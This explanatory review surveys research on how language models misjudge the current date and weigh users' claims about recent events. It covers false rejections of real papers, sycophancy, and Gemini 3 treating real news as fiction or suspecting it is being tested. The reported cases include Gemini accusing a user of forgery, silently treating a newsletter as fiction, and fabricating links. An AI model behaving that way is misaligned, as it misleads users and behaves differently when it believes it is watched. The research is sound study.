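The Stanford results indicate that a model can state today's date correctly and still treat a recent year as the future when it predicts the next word. If its choice of tense fits 2024 but its system prompt gives the year as 2026, it might answer a question about "today" correctly and then write that "in 2025 there will be" an election which is already over. No experiment has shown whether this explains Gemini 3's well-known disbelief in the date. The models tested were open and had at most 27 billion parameters, and the work on their internal mechanisms used only the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2. None of the tests included a user who claims that something has happened, so they don't measure how often a model denies such claims.

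Some evidence comes from large commercial models, though on a different question. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished its districts, which changed a great many addresses in one day. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province various old addresses belong to. Twenty of the models had learned about the change, in the sense that they named the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of those 20 mostly answered with the old provinces, and gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers.

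Phan and Nguyen then gave the models 80 addresses with the province left out and told them the date in various ways. With today's date in the system prompt and reasoning (the working that a model writes before its answer) turned off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province 68–100% of the time. The date worked better in the question itself, written as "as of" plus the month and year. For GPT-6 without reasoning, this cut the share of purely old answers by 74 percentage points compared with putting today's date in the system prompt. With reasoning on and the date in the question, seven of eight models gave no purely old answers. When the date was only in the system prompt, GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still gave 70–78% old answers, even with reasoning on.

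Phan and Nguyen tentatively suggest that a date in the system prompt sets the present, while a date in the question sets the time the question is about. A model could treat late 2026 as the present without applying that date to an address. The researchers also offered six models a tool for looking up the date, without telling them to use it. Five never did. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, used it for 29% of the questions and then gave the old province every time.

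Some of these old answers may come from a reasonable reading of the question, since someone who names a district that no longer exists might want to know which province it used to be in. Phan and Nguyen checked this by asking about wards under their new names, with no district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 85–93% of their answers, so they had probably read the old addresses as questions about the old provinces. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform, so this reading doesn't explain its old answers.

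The study covers one reform in one language, and the researchers planned the date experiments only after seeing their main results. It also tests changes that were already in the models' training data, so a correct date only has to help the model recall what it learned, which isn't possible for a claim about events after the training cutoff.

A model may receive a date even when its user hasn't supplied one. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could give the day's date even with an empty system prompt, because OpenAI's servers had added the date. Dates also affect answers that have nothing to do with time. When the researchers gave nine open models different dates in 2024, accuracy varied by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 on mathematics problems, and no date was consistently better than the others.

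Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, found similar instability when they swapped one plausible date for another, which changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. They also searched for the dates that disrupted the models most. For two Llama models, whose hidden preamble gives a knowledge cutoff next to the current date, some dates far from the present cut accuracy by as much as 36.5 points, mostly because the models refused to answer. The date in a prompt clearly affects a model's answers, but the model doesn't reliably treat it as the current date.

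### "In December"

People often leave out the year. Someone who asks what happened "in December" usually means the most recent December, but a model may pick one from long ago. The forum post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* reports that GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" to the title question when given no system prompt and asked for a one-word answer. The model also answered "Yes" when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December, and it named Adolf Hitler when asked who ruled Germany on the 7th of December.

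The German example suggests that the model was matching a familiar date. GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability of 100% when asked whether the people ruling Germany on 7 December were Nazis, but only 20% when the date was 12 December. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, so the day and month alone may have led the model to answer as if the question were about the Second World War.

The writer hypothesizes that training text often lacks a date. When someone on a forum writes "in June", readers at the time know which June, but the model gets the text without its posting date. The writer admits that this doesn't explain why the older GPT-4o made the mistake less often than GPT-4.1. Readers suggested that demanding a one-word answer makes the question look like part of a history exam and prevents the model from asking which year the user means. One reader couldn't reproduce the answers in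 Anthropic's chat application, where the system prompt includes the date.

A reply to that discussion, *Why does ChatGPT think mammoths were alive December*, gives good reasons to doubt that confusion about time fully explains the error. ChatGPT correctly answered "No" for Neanderthals, Steller's sea cows and several other extinct animals, and it got the mammoths wrong even without the one-word limit. These were informal tests of models from 2025 and earlier, and nobody seems to have measured how common the error is in current models.

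The same writer found that ChatGPT, when asked in 2025 whether there had been a US presidential election "last week", answered "Yes" and described the elections of 7 November 2023, then added that there was no presidential election that year. Users often describe news this way, and a model that has the wrong date will misjudge which week they mean. Writing the full date in the question is an easy precaution. In the Vietnamese tests, even the word "currently" worked about as well as a date for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

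## How a model weighs a user's claim against its memory

Even a model that uses the right date has to weigh what the user says against what it learned in training. A user's statement is evidence, because people rarely make up news, but it may not be enough to establish a surprising claim. In experiments, models have called real recent work fake because they didn't recognise it, and have dropped correct answers because a user disagreed.

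### Contradicted facts and unfamiliar ones

Some claims about recent events contradict a fact the model learned. For example, a user might mention "President Moreau" when the training text is full of articles about President Hale, so the model has a strong competing answer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict, because the text in the context window contradicts what the weights contain.

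Other claims concern something the training text never mentioned, such as a phone that went on sale last month. Nothing in the model's memory contradicts the claim, but the model has no record of the phone, just as it would have none if the user had made the name up. A model that wrongly rejects such a claim typically denies that the phone exists, whereas with the president it typically repeats the old name.

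The two cases are much alike as evidence, though, because the training text can't show what happened after it ended. Both depend on how likely such a change has been since then.

Many experiments on this conflict use facts that don't change. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a question that follows the statement "The capital of France is London". A model that ignores this statement is right, but a model that ignored what a user said about President Moreau would be wrong. The paper cites a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, in which models often kept to a memorised fact when the text they were given contradicted it.

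Models seem to resist correction more on facts that change, which is the opposite of what a user with news needs. *Understanding the Interplay* reports that whether a fact is changeable or disputed was the most consistent predictor of a model's resistance to contrary text, and a better one than how well known the fact was. One possible reason is that the training text contains several versions of such a fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studies cases in which a model has learned both the old and new answers but still gives the old one. It suggests that older facts may have a stronger influence because they appeared more often in pre-training, but it tests this only indirectly.

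The plausibility of the user's claim also matters. *Task Matters* (2025) distinguishes plausible from implausible contradictions. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, the claim that Mars's gravity caused them is a plausible contradiction. For news, plausibility also depends on the date. A change of president is unlikely within a week of a model's cutoff but fairly likely within four years.

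### A worked example

Bayes' theorem shows how much a claim should change the odds. Let p be the chance that the event has happened since the cutoff, a the chance that a user mentions it if it has happened, and b the chance that a user claims it if it hasn't. The chance that the event happened, given that a user claims it did, is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose, for illustration, that a rare event had a 0.2% chance of happening since the cutoff, and that users mention such an event in 5% of conversations if it has happened and falsely claim it in 1 of every 100,000 if it hasn't. Consider a million possible events like this, each with one conversation in which it might come up. About 2,000 of the events have happened, and users mention 100 of them. The other 998,000 haven't happened, but users claim that about 10 of them have. About 91% of the claims (100 of 110) are therefore true.

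| Assumptions | True claims per million | False claims per million | Chance that a claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| The model assumes that almost no time has passed (p = 0.001%) | 0.5 | 10 | 5% |
| Users invent such claims once in 1,000 conversations | 100 | 998 | 9% |

The second row shows how misjudging the date can distort a model's estimate. If the cutoff was six months ago and the chance of the event grows steadily, a 0.2% chance over the whole period corresponds to 0.001% over about the first 22 hours. A model that uses the lower figure is reasoning as if the user were writing the day after its training text ended. A rough date is enough to avoid this mistake. A model that assumed three months had passed instead of six would still put the claim at 83%, and one that assumed about 18 days would put it at 50%.

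The third row depends on how often people make such claims falsely. That rate includes misread headlines, jokes and fiction as well as lies, so it differs between settings. A person testing a chatbot makes far more false claims than someone asking about train times. A model that treats every user as a tester will reject a lot of true news, even if it has the date right.

The 5% matters only in relation to the rate of false claims. Dividing the 5% by that rate gives 5,000, so a user is 5,000 times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 499 by 5,000 gives odds of about 10 to 1 that the claim is true. These odds would stay the same if users mentioned real events half as often and also made up events half as often.

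If an event is more common, a model can make one mistaken assumption and still judge a report of it likely to be true. In the earlier estimate, a given minister had about a 12% chance of leaving within half a year. With the starting rates for true and false claims, a report of a departure is then almost certainly true. The probability falls to 76% if the model assumes that only 22 hours have passed, or to 87% if it assumes that users invent such reports once in 1,000 conversations. With both assumptions, it falls to 3%.

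Even when claims have a 91% chance of being true, about one in eleven is false, so a model that accepted them all would still mislead some users. Repeating a claim adds little evidence, since a mistaken user would repeat it too. An independent report would add much more. Language models don't normally carry out this calculation, but it gives a standard for judging their responses.

### Real papers taken for fakes

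*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how models judge real things that may not have been in their training data. Chatbots sometimes invent scientific references, and conferences have begun to use software to catch these fakes. The researchers gave each model the details of a reference, such as its authors, title, venue and year, and asked it to label the reference as valid, hallucinated (made up) or uncertain without looking anything up.

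The main test mixed real papers from 2021 to 2023 with fabricated references. Another set had 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and 148 fabricated ones. The false-positive rate is the share of real papers that a model labels as hallucinated, leaving out those it calls uncertain. A cutoff marked "by" is Kim and colleagues' estimate of the latest likely date, given because the developer gave none.

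| Model | Cutoff | False positives, 2021–2023 papers | False positives, 2024–2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | by October 2025 | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | by August 2025 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 22.8% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
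| DeepSeek-V3.2 | by October 2024 | 70.2% | 75.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | by August 2024 | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| Mistral Large | by mid-2025 | 25.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 53.3% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | July 2024 | 62.3% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | by June 2025 | 55.1% | 88.7% |

Llama 4 Maverick rejected about one in seven real papers from the earlier years and three in four from the later ones. GPT-5.1 caught 96% of the recent fabrications, mainly because it rejected nearly everything. If 2% of recent references were fabricated, a verdict of "hallucinated" from GPT-5.1 would raise the chance that a reference was fake from 2% to only 2.5%, while the same verdict from Opus 4.7 would raise it to about 17%.

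A later cutoff reduces false rejections but doesn't eliminate them. GPT-5.1 rejected 56% of the real papers from 2024 and 99% of those from 2025. GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is eleven months later, rejected 28% and 57% respectively. All the 2024 papers came out before GPT-5.4's cutoff, so recency can't explain why it rejected more than a quarter of them. It also rejected 23% of the papers from 2021 to 2023, which suggests that it tends to reject papers of any age. Kim and colleagues add that a model may fail to recognise an obscure paper from well within its training period.

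The comparison between developers supports the same conclusion. Qwen3-235B, which has a cutoff of June 2025, rejected 81% of the recent papers, while Sonnet 4.6, with a cutoff perhaps two months later, rejected 12%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro share a cutoff, but Flash rejected more than twice as many papers as Pro. Kim and colleagues think that differences in training, such as how a model learns to respond when it is unsure, matter more than the cutoff.

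The Claude models might have done well because they remembered the papers. To check, the researchers gave three models the titles of 150 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and asked who wrote them. GPT-5.1, which had rejected 92% of the papers, couldn't identify who wrote any of them. Opus 4.7 could for 29%, and it had accepted 84% of the rest. A model can therefore fail to recognise a paper without concluding that it is fake. Opus 4.7 also caught 72% of the recent fabrications, although many of those had faults that a model could spot without knowing the paper, such as a date in the future.

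The models reacted very differently to a reminder that their training data had a cutoff and an instruction to answer "uncertain" when in doubt. Qwen3-235B answered "uncertain" for nearly all references, old and new. GPT-5.1 did so for 94% of new references but also 53% of old ones. Sonnet 4.6 was the most selective, answering "uncertain" for 49% of new references and 9% of old ones. Its false-positive rate on the new references it still judged fell from 18.6% to 9.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results changed little.

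These rates probably overstate how often a model would deny a recent paper that a user only mentions. A request to look for fabrications gives the model a reason to expect some, much like raising the rate of false claims in the worked example. Rewording the prompt moved a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the ranking of the models stayed nearly the same. The service behind a model's name can also change. With an identical prompt, Opus 4.7 rejected 7.2% of the older papers in May 2026 and 15.4% in September.

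Newer models have similar trouble with news. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on news from after their cutoffs. When asked whether a passage was fabricated, the models answered yes for invented articles but also for nearly half of the genuine ones.

A model can also misjudge where its knowledge ends. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* found that the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fell to the level of guessing on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but the model still claimed to know facts from the next seven quarters. If a user mentions an event from those quarters, the model may take its lack of information as evidence that the event didn't happen.

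### A user's word against a document

Whether a model accepts a claim also depends on where the claim comes from. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about common sense and arithmetic. The models came from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with base and post-trained versions counted separately.

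Each question came in 13 versions. One had no added claim, four had a right or wrong answer from either a user or a document, and eight had an answer from both, in every combination of right and wrong and in both orders. The researchers then estimated how much a correct answer from each source multiplied the odds that the model would answer correctly. For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, a correct answer from a document multiplied the odds by 10.5 and one from a user by 7.9. The odds were about 70 times higher if the model had also answered the question correctly without an added claim.

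Dividing the user's figure by the document's gives 0.75 for GPT-4o, and any ratio below 1 means that the document has more influence. The ratio was below 1 in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, with an average of 0.895. So documents influence most models more than users do, but usually not by much. The ratio ranged from 0.43, for a small Qwen3 model with reasoning turned on, to 1.55, for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B.

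Post-training shifts models toward trusting documents over users. The average ratio for the Llama models fell from 1.19, which favours users, to 0.85, which favours documents. For Qwen3 it fell from 0.95 to 0.84. Li, Chu and colleagues suggest that post-training may favour authoritative sources. Trusting documents more would help a model accept news from a search result, but it could also lead the model to believe an outdated page over a user who is right.

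The preference may be weaker in conversation than these averages suggest. The researchers wrote some claims from a bare template and others in natural wording that fitted the question. With natural wording, the ratio rose to nearly 1 on both sets of questions, so it hardly mattered whether the claim came from a user or a document.

Giving more weight to documents didn't make the models good at telling right claims from wrong ones. When a model's own answer was wrong and a source supplied the right one, the model adopted it 78–90% of the time on average. When its own answer was right and the source was wrong, it kept its answer only 31–41% of the time. It was slightly better at resisting wrong claims from users than from documents.

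Fine-tuning on a mixture of right and wrong claims raised the share of correct answers that Qwen3-8B kept when given a false claim from 18% to 67%, but lowered the share of correct claims it adopted from 92% to 65%. Part of the gain therefore came from accepting fewer claims of either kind. The gain was larger than the loss, though, so the model also became better at telling correct claims from false ones.

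A model can reject a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem by working out the problem itself, but it can't use reasoning alone to check news, such as who won an election held after its training ended.

### Giving way to the user

False acceptance is often a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested for sycophancy by checking whether models echoed a user's opinion, withdrew a correct answer when the user objected, or accepted a false premise in a question. The rate of sycophancy was zero in 22 of 24 combinations of model, prompt and test. The paper interprets this as a sign that the tests have become too easy for current models.

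Other tests still find substantial sycophancy. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the question "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, although it contains no information about the subject. When users made false counter-claims, models reversed 13–27.5% of their correct judgements. o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, reversed 18%.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, asked two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They made the test harder by suggesting the wrong option that another model had found most tempting. All four models followed false claims from other sources as well as from users. A user's claim had more effect than a neutral third party's, but much less than one from an apparently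 credible source such as an expert or a reference work. The models followed a source more often when its stated record of accuracy was higher.

Results from a lookup tool were especially persuasive, and for most models they were nearly as persuasive when a user merely reported them. So a model will probably be more willing to accept that someone has resigned if the user says a news agency reported it, whether or not the agency did.

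In some trials, Shapira and colleagues told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's false claim had about as much effect as in the other trials, though it should have had less if the models agreed only to please the user. The researchers conclude that this kind of sycophancy is largely a matter of giving a user's word too much weight as evidence.

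That is a problem for developers, because a model needs the same openness to accept true news. In another test, half the claims corrected a mistake by the model and half contradicted a right answer. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and a trustworthy source's answer 98% of the time. Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected most of the trustworthy source's answers, including corrections it should have accepted.

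That comparison alone could just mean that Opus 5 was surer of its answers. But a similar pattern appeared within each model when prompts warned it against deferring to users. The more these prompts reduced a model's deference to users, the less it followed reliable sources. When the researchers switched off a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their other abilities stayed largely intact. None of these questions were about recent events, but a developer who trains a model to stand up to users could easily make it deny true news more often.

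Training a model to be friendly pushes it the other way. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on conversations whose replies they had made warmer while trying to keep the content the same. They then tested the models on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

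On plain questions, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11 points when the user added a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and to 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. The paper's abstract gives a larger increase in errors, 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four tests range from 4.9 to 8.6 points.

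The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes how an original model and its warm version answered a question about whether Adolf Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original replied that Hitler had died in the Berlin bunker. The warm version said that many people believed he had escaped and that declassified American documents supported the idea.

Fine-tuning can itself damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models to sound cold. Depending on the model and test, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before the training to 13 points lower, so warmth is the likely cause of the warm models' extra errors. The warm models had learned the right answers to many of the questions they got wrong. A model has no learned answer about last week's news, so a warm model may well agree with false claims about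 it even more often.

### Which false claims a model can reject

A model can reject some false claims about an event it has never read about. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, separated claims that general knowledge can refute from those it can't. They used GPT-4o-mini, which has a cutoff of October 2023.

The researchers first asked the model what it knew about 20 news topics and kept the eight on which it reported no reliable knowledge, including the 2024 Paris Olympics and a bridge collapse in Baltimore. GPT-4o then wrote 800 false claims about these events. GPT-4o-mini judged each claim and chose the basis for its verdict from four options.

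| Basis reported by the model | False claims |
|---|---|
| No reliable basis | 398 |
| General knowledge of the topic | 370 |
| Resemblance to a known conspiracy theory | 31 |
| A specific fact from training | 1 |

The model could use general knowledge to reject a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips in people, which is false whatever happened at the Forum's 2024 meeting in Davos, but it could not reject a wrong but ordinary detail about a recent event this way. The model had no basis for judging 17% of the false claims about the Davos meeting, where many of the conspiracy theories were older than its training cutoff, compared with 55–63% for the Olympics, the Baltimore bridge and two other events.

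Guo and colleagues had the model play the part of various American adults and rate how believable claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. It rated a sample of the false claims and 40 true claims about the same events. The true claims averaged 4.03, near the middle of the scale. False claims that general knowledge could refute averaged 1.27 points lower. False claims that the model had no basis for refuting averaged only 0.28 points lower, so its ratings barely distinguished them from true news.

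This classification relies on the model's report of its own knowledge, which can be wrong, as the Llama example showed. But the ratings fit the classification well. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on the claims for which it reported no basis, with a gap of 0.88 points. Its training data run to January 2025, so they probably include reports of some of the true events.

A claim's wording can help a model somewhat when it lacks facts. Guo and colleagues described common persuasion techniques, such as appeals to fear, to GPT-4o-mini and reminded it that true claims use them too. On the claims it had no basis to judge, the gap widened from 0.28 to 1.66 points. The false claims in this test were written to persuade, and the method helps against claims of that kind. A user's remark that the transport minister resigned last week contains few such clues, whether it is true or based on a misread headline.

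## When real news is taken for fiction or a test

A language model can have accurate news in its context window and still treat it as invented. It may treat the news as a trick by the user, or the whole conversation as a story or a test. The best-known examples involve Google's Gemini models. These examples are harder to explain than an ordinary false denial because the model had good evidence, which it had sometimes found by searching the web.

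### Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes his account. Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. It rejected the date and kept generating reasons why he must be joking or trying to trick it.

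He then showed it articles and images from 2025. The model called them all fake and accused him of making them with generative AI. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were machine-written and listed the supposed signs. When he gave it results from Google Image Search, it cited tiny details in the thumbnails as evidence that they were fake.

Karpathy eventually realised he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. With the tool on, the model searched the web and accepted the date. BusinessGhana reports that the model confirmed headlines he had already given it, including one about a delay to the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, and wrote, "My internal clock was wrong." It also apologised for "gaslighting" him.

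Karpathy thought he might have been using an earlier version of the model with "a stale system prompt". An old or missing date in the prompt could explain why the model started with the wrong year, but not why it then rejected so much evidence. This was a single conversation, known only from Karpathy's account, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem was. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that other users replied with similar stories, some about who a country's leader was.

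### Why more evidence may not help

Like a user's claim, an article or image is evidence for a date to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the date is real than if the user is playing a trick.

Suppose a model gives a 1% chance that the user's date is real and a 99% chance that the user is playing a trick. Someone playing an elaborate trick would also produce articles and images. If the model thinks this evidence is equally likely whether the date is real or the user is playing a trick, the chance stays at 1% however many articles the user adds. If each article were instead twice as likely when the date is real, five independent articles would raise the chance to only 24%.

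Search results are much stronger evidence, because a user can't easily control what a search engine returns. If pages from 2025 were 1,000 times as likely to appear when the date was real as when it was a trick, one search would raise the chance that the date was real from 1% to 91%. This may be why the same headlines persuaded Gemini 3 when they came from the search tool but not when they came from Karpathy.

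The main mistake in this example is the 99% figure, since very few users forge a year's worth of news. Gemini 3 also saw signs of fakery in real pictures, so it counted evidence for the date as evidence against it.

A model can make the worse mistake of suspecting that someone has staged the entire situation, including the search tool. Search results are then no more convincing than anything the user provides, and nothing in its context window can settle whether the situation is real.

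### Real news in the reasoning traces

Google shows users a lightly summarised trace of Gemini's reasoning. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, read these traces while Gemini 3 was editing her work. She described them in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a LessWrong post from November 2025 that Mowshowitz discusses at length.

The system prompt correctly gave the date as 18 November 2025. Gemini 3 took that for a future date and decided to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". It also doubted that GPT-5 was a real model. It then returned the edits Blair had asked for, and only the trace showed that it had read her reporting as fiction.

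Blair also reports that Gemini often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99%. It sometimes searched the web to check, and the results often made it more convinced. During a casual coding task, it put the chance that it was being evaluated at anywhere from 10% to 65%. Such a wide range suggests these figures don't reflect a stable estimate.

Three months later, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a blog post that also appeared on LessWrong, described the same habit in Gemini 3 Pro with search switched on. Asked who leads the US Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth, but it wrote in its trace that the news it had found came from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, which "screams alternate reality or satire". Asked which language models were the most advanced, it described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 in its trace as fictional, though both are real.

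Another question was about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House. Gemini found reports of the episode but called them "almost certainly simulated" and concluded that someone was testing how it handled information about the future. The prompt gave the current date, 12 February 2026, and Gemini treated this as further evidence of a test. So a correct date doesn't necessarily help, because a model that already suspects a test can read the date as part of it.

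Gemini did not accept the news as real, but it still planned to answer from the search results as "current reality". According to the writer, it nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a similar gap in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, when they put false facts in its system prompt. When the model went along with a false fact, it almost always said that the fact came from the prompt. They also used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activations into the words they point towards. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it didn't. Apparently, a model can go along with a statement while its activations still mark it as false.

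That experiment doesn't show how models represent true news, since most of the facts in the lens test contradicted what the model had learned. But Sutradhar and Roger also trained versions of the model to treat facts in the prompt as their own knowledge. These versions still tended to attribute events to the prompt if they were dated after the cutoff. Attributing news to its source is sensible, but Gemini went further and wrongly called the news fictional.

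### Later years as fiction

One explanation is that a model learns about the period after its training data ends mostly from forecasts and fiction. If its training text ends in January 2025, it has learned about November 2025 from sales projections, conference announcements, climate targets and novels, but not from news reports. A model that doesn't account for this will mistake a real report from November 2025 for another forecast or story.

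*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes asking Gemini for the most surprising events of 2026 so far. Gemini's trace includes the possibilities that the question might be a request for predictions or that the system clock might be wrong. It ends with the interpretation that the user wanted a forecast written as current news.

A complaint posted on Google's developer forum in April 2025, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, describes another case. Gemini 2.5 gave the current date as 3 April 2025, then flagged dates in a user's document as being in the future, including those of the southern California fires of January 2025 and of web pages the user had visited on 1 April. The model could state the date and still treat earlier dates as the future, much as the associative year can stay the same when a prompt changes the year a model states.

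If training text alone explained the problem, though, every model with an old cutoff should have it to a similar degree. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) tested this idea with 800 prompts that asked models to summarise documents dated 2026. Another model judged how often the answers or reasoning expressed doubt that it was 2026. The paper calls this doubt "date confusion".

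The researchers then fine-tuned a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pre-training, using 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show date confusion. They changed only which model had written the answers. The fine-tuned model had date confusion when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were the ones Olmo 3 had learned from, which two other models had written. Answers by the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave further evidence that the choice of answers mattered.

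So the same pre-trained model can end up with or without the habit, which means that pre-training text alone can't cause it. The habit could still have begun with that text, because the experiment doesn't show how Gemini 3.1 Pro acquired it.

The researchers next looked at the 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date.

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Date confusion |
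|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| Prompts left out | Gemini's | Yes, almost unchanged |

The last row is surprising because deleting Gemini's answers about dates hardly reduced the habit, while replacing them removed it. The model seems to need examples of someone handling recent dates normally. Without any, it picks up the habit from Gemini's other answers, even though they don't mention dates. Google DeepMind can't say exactly how. Those answers may contain milder signs of the habit that the filter missed, or the model may infer from them what sort of assistant it is and treat dates as that assistant would.

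### Training in artificial scenarios

Blair instead attributes the suspicion to Google using too much reinforcement learning on various evaluations. This training scores a model's attempts at tasks, many of them artificial. A model that guessed "this is a test" would be right nearly every time during such training but nearly always wrong with real users. Blair also speculates that nobody at Google removed the suspicion because it improved Gemini's test scores.

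Gemini's traces mention tests and a possible "testing mode". The word "contaminated" in Blair's title suggests another possible link to tests. Gemini 3 had learned a marker string that test makers put in their documents to help developers filter them out of training data. The model may therefore have learned from the tests themselves. However, Mowshowitz points out that the string also appears in ordinary posts about tests, and that Google filters out tests by their contents rather than by the string.

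Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the direct cause. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* tested versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro that, after pre-training, had received only Gemini's supervised fine-tuning on example answers. They behaved much like the released models across a range of safety tests, including in how often they recognised that they were being tested. One reader objected that the tests might miss what reinforcement learning changes, but the fine-tuned version of Gemini 3 Flash also had date confusion, so that model didn't need reinforcement learning to develop it.

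Newer Gemini models could still have picked up the habit indirectly, if reinforcement learning gave it to an older Gemini model and Google used that model's answers to fine-tune the newer ones. Google DeepMind notes that a "teacher" model's behaviour is fairly easy to pass on. For 2,327 of the 10,000 prompts, an answer mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. Swapping those answers affected date confusion no more than swapping a similar number at random would have, which counts against a simple version of this explanation.

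### Suspicion of planted instructions

Developers also train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read. A model trained this way might start to distrust text in general. Gemini 3's accusations against Karpathy could come from this kind of training.

The rest of the evidence fits this explanation poorly. Attackers usually plant instructions in material that a model retrieves, so this training should make a model especially likely to doubt search results. Yet Gemini 3 accepted what its search tool returned far more readily than what Karpathy told it. In the February traces, the news reports contained no instructions to resist, and Gemini labelled them satire or a simulation, not an attack, and then used them. This explanation is the weakest of those available, and nobody seems to have tested it.

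A controlled experiment supports only the role of fine-tuning answers. The accounts of how the habit first arose are conjecture. The most plausible is probably that pre-training made later years look like fiction, and that Google's fine-tuning examples preserved this impression while other developers' examples corrected it.

### What the mistake costs

The most obvious problem is waste. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the model used a lot of time and tokens on theories about why its search results came from the future, and developers usually pay for those tokens. Some of the doubt can also reach the user. Gemini's reasoning trace about *The Charlie Kirk Show* included the option of adding a disclaimer to a true report, though only "if necessary".

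The damage can be harder to notice when the model is working on someone's text. Gemini's trace about Blair's newsletter included a plan to check the text for flow, clarity and internal consistency. Those checks would suit a story, but a newsletter also needs correct facts. If Blair had given a wrong score for GPT-5, a model that treated GPT-5 as imaginary would have had no reason to query it. In a humouring reply like this, the model goes along with the user without telling them it is treating the text as fiction, and the user may take the reply for an ordinary one.

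In programming, a model can mistake a correct date for a fault. *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, another post on Google's forum, describes a user who showed Gemini a picture of a log with a 2026 date. The model assumed the log had a bug. A user in the thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* complained about having to track down the cause of such problems, because it isn't immediately obvious that the model has the date wrong.

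The post *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a case in Google's coding tool. While converting a website to another format, Gemini offered to add links to support claims about a war. It made up the links, none of which worked, and then explained that it had thought 2026 was in the future. The user got several good, current links from the ordinary Gemini chatbot instead. These are individual complaints, and a model's explanation of its own mistake may be wrong, but they show how the error can end up in finished work.

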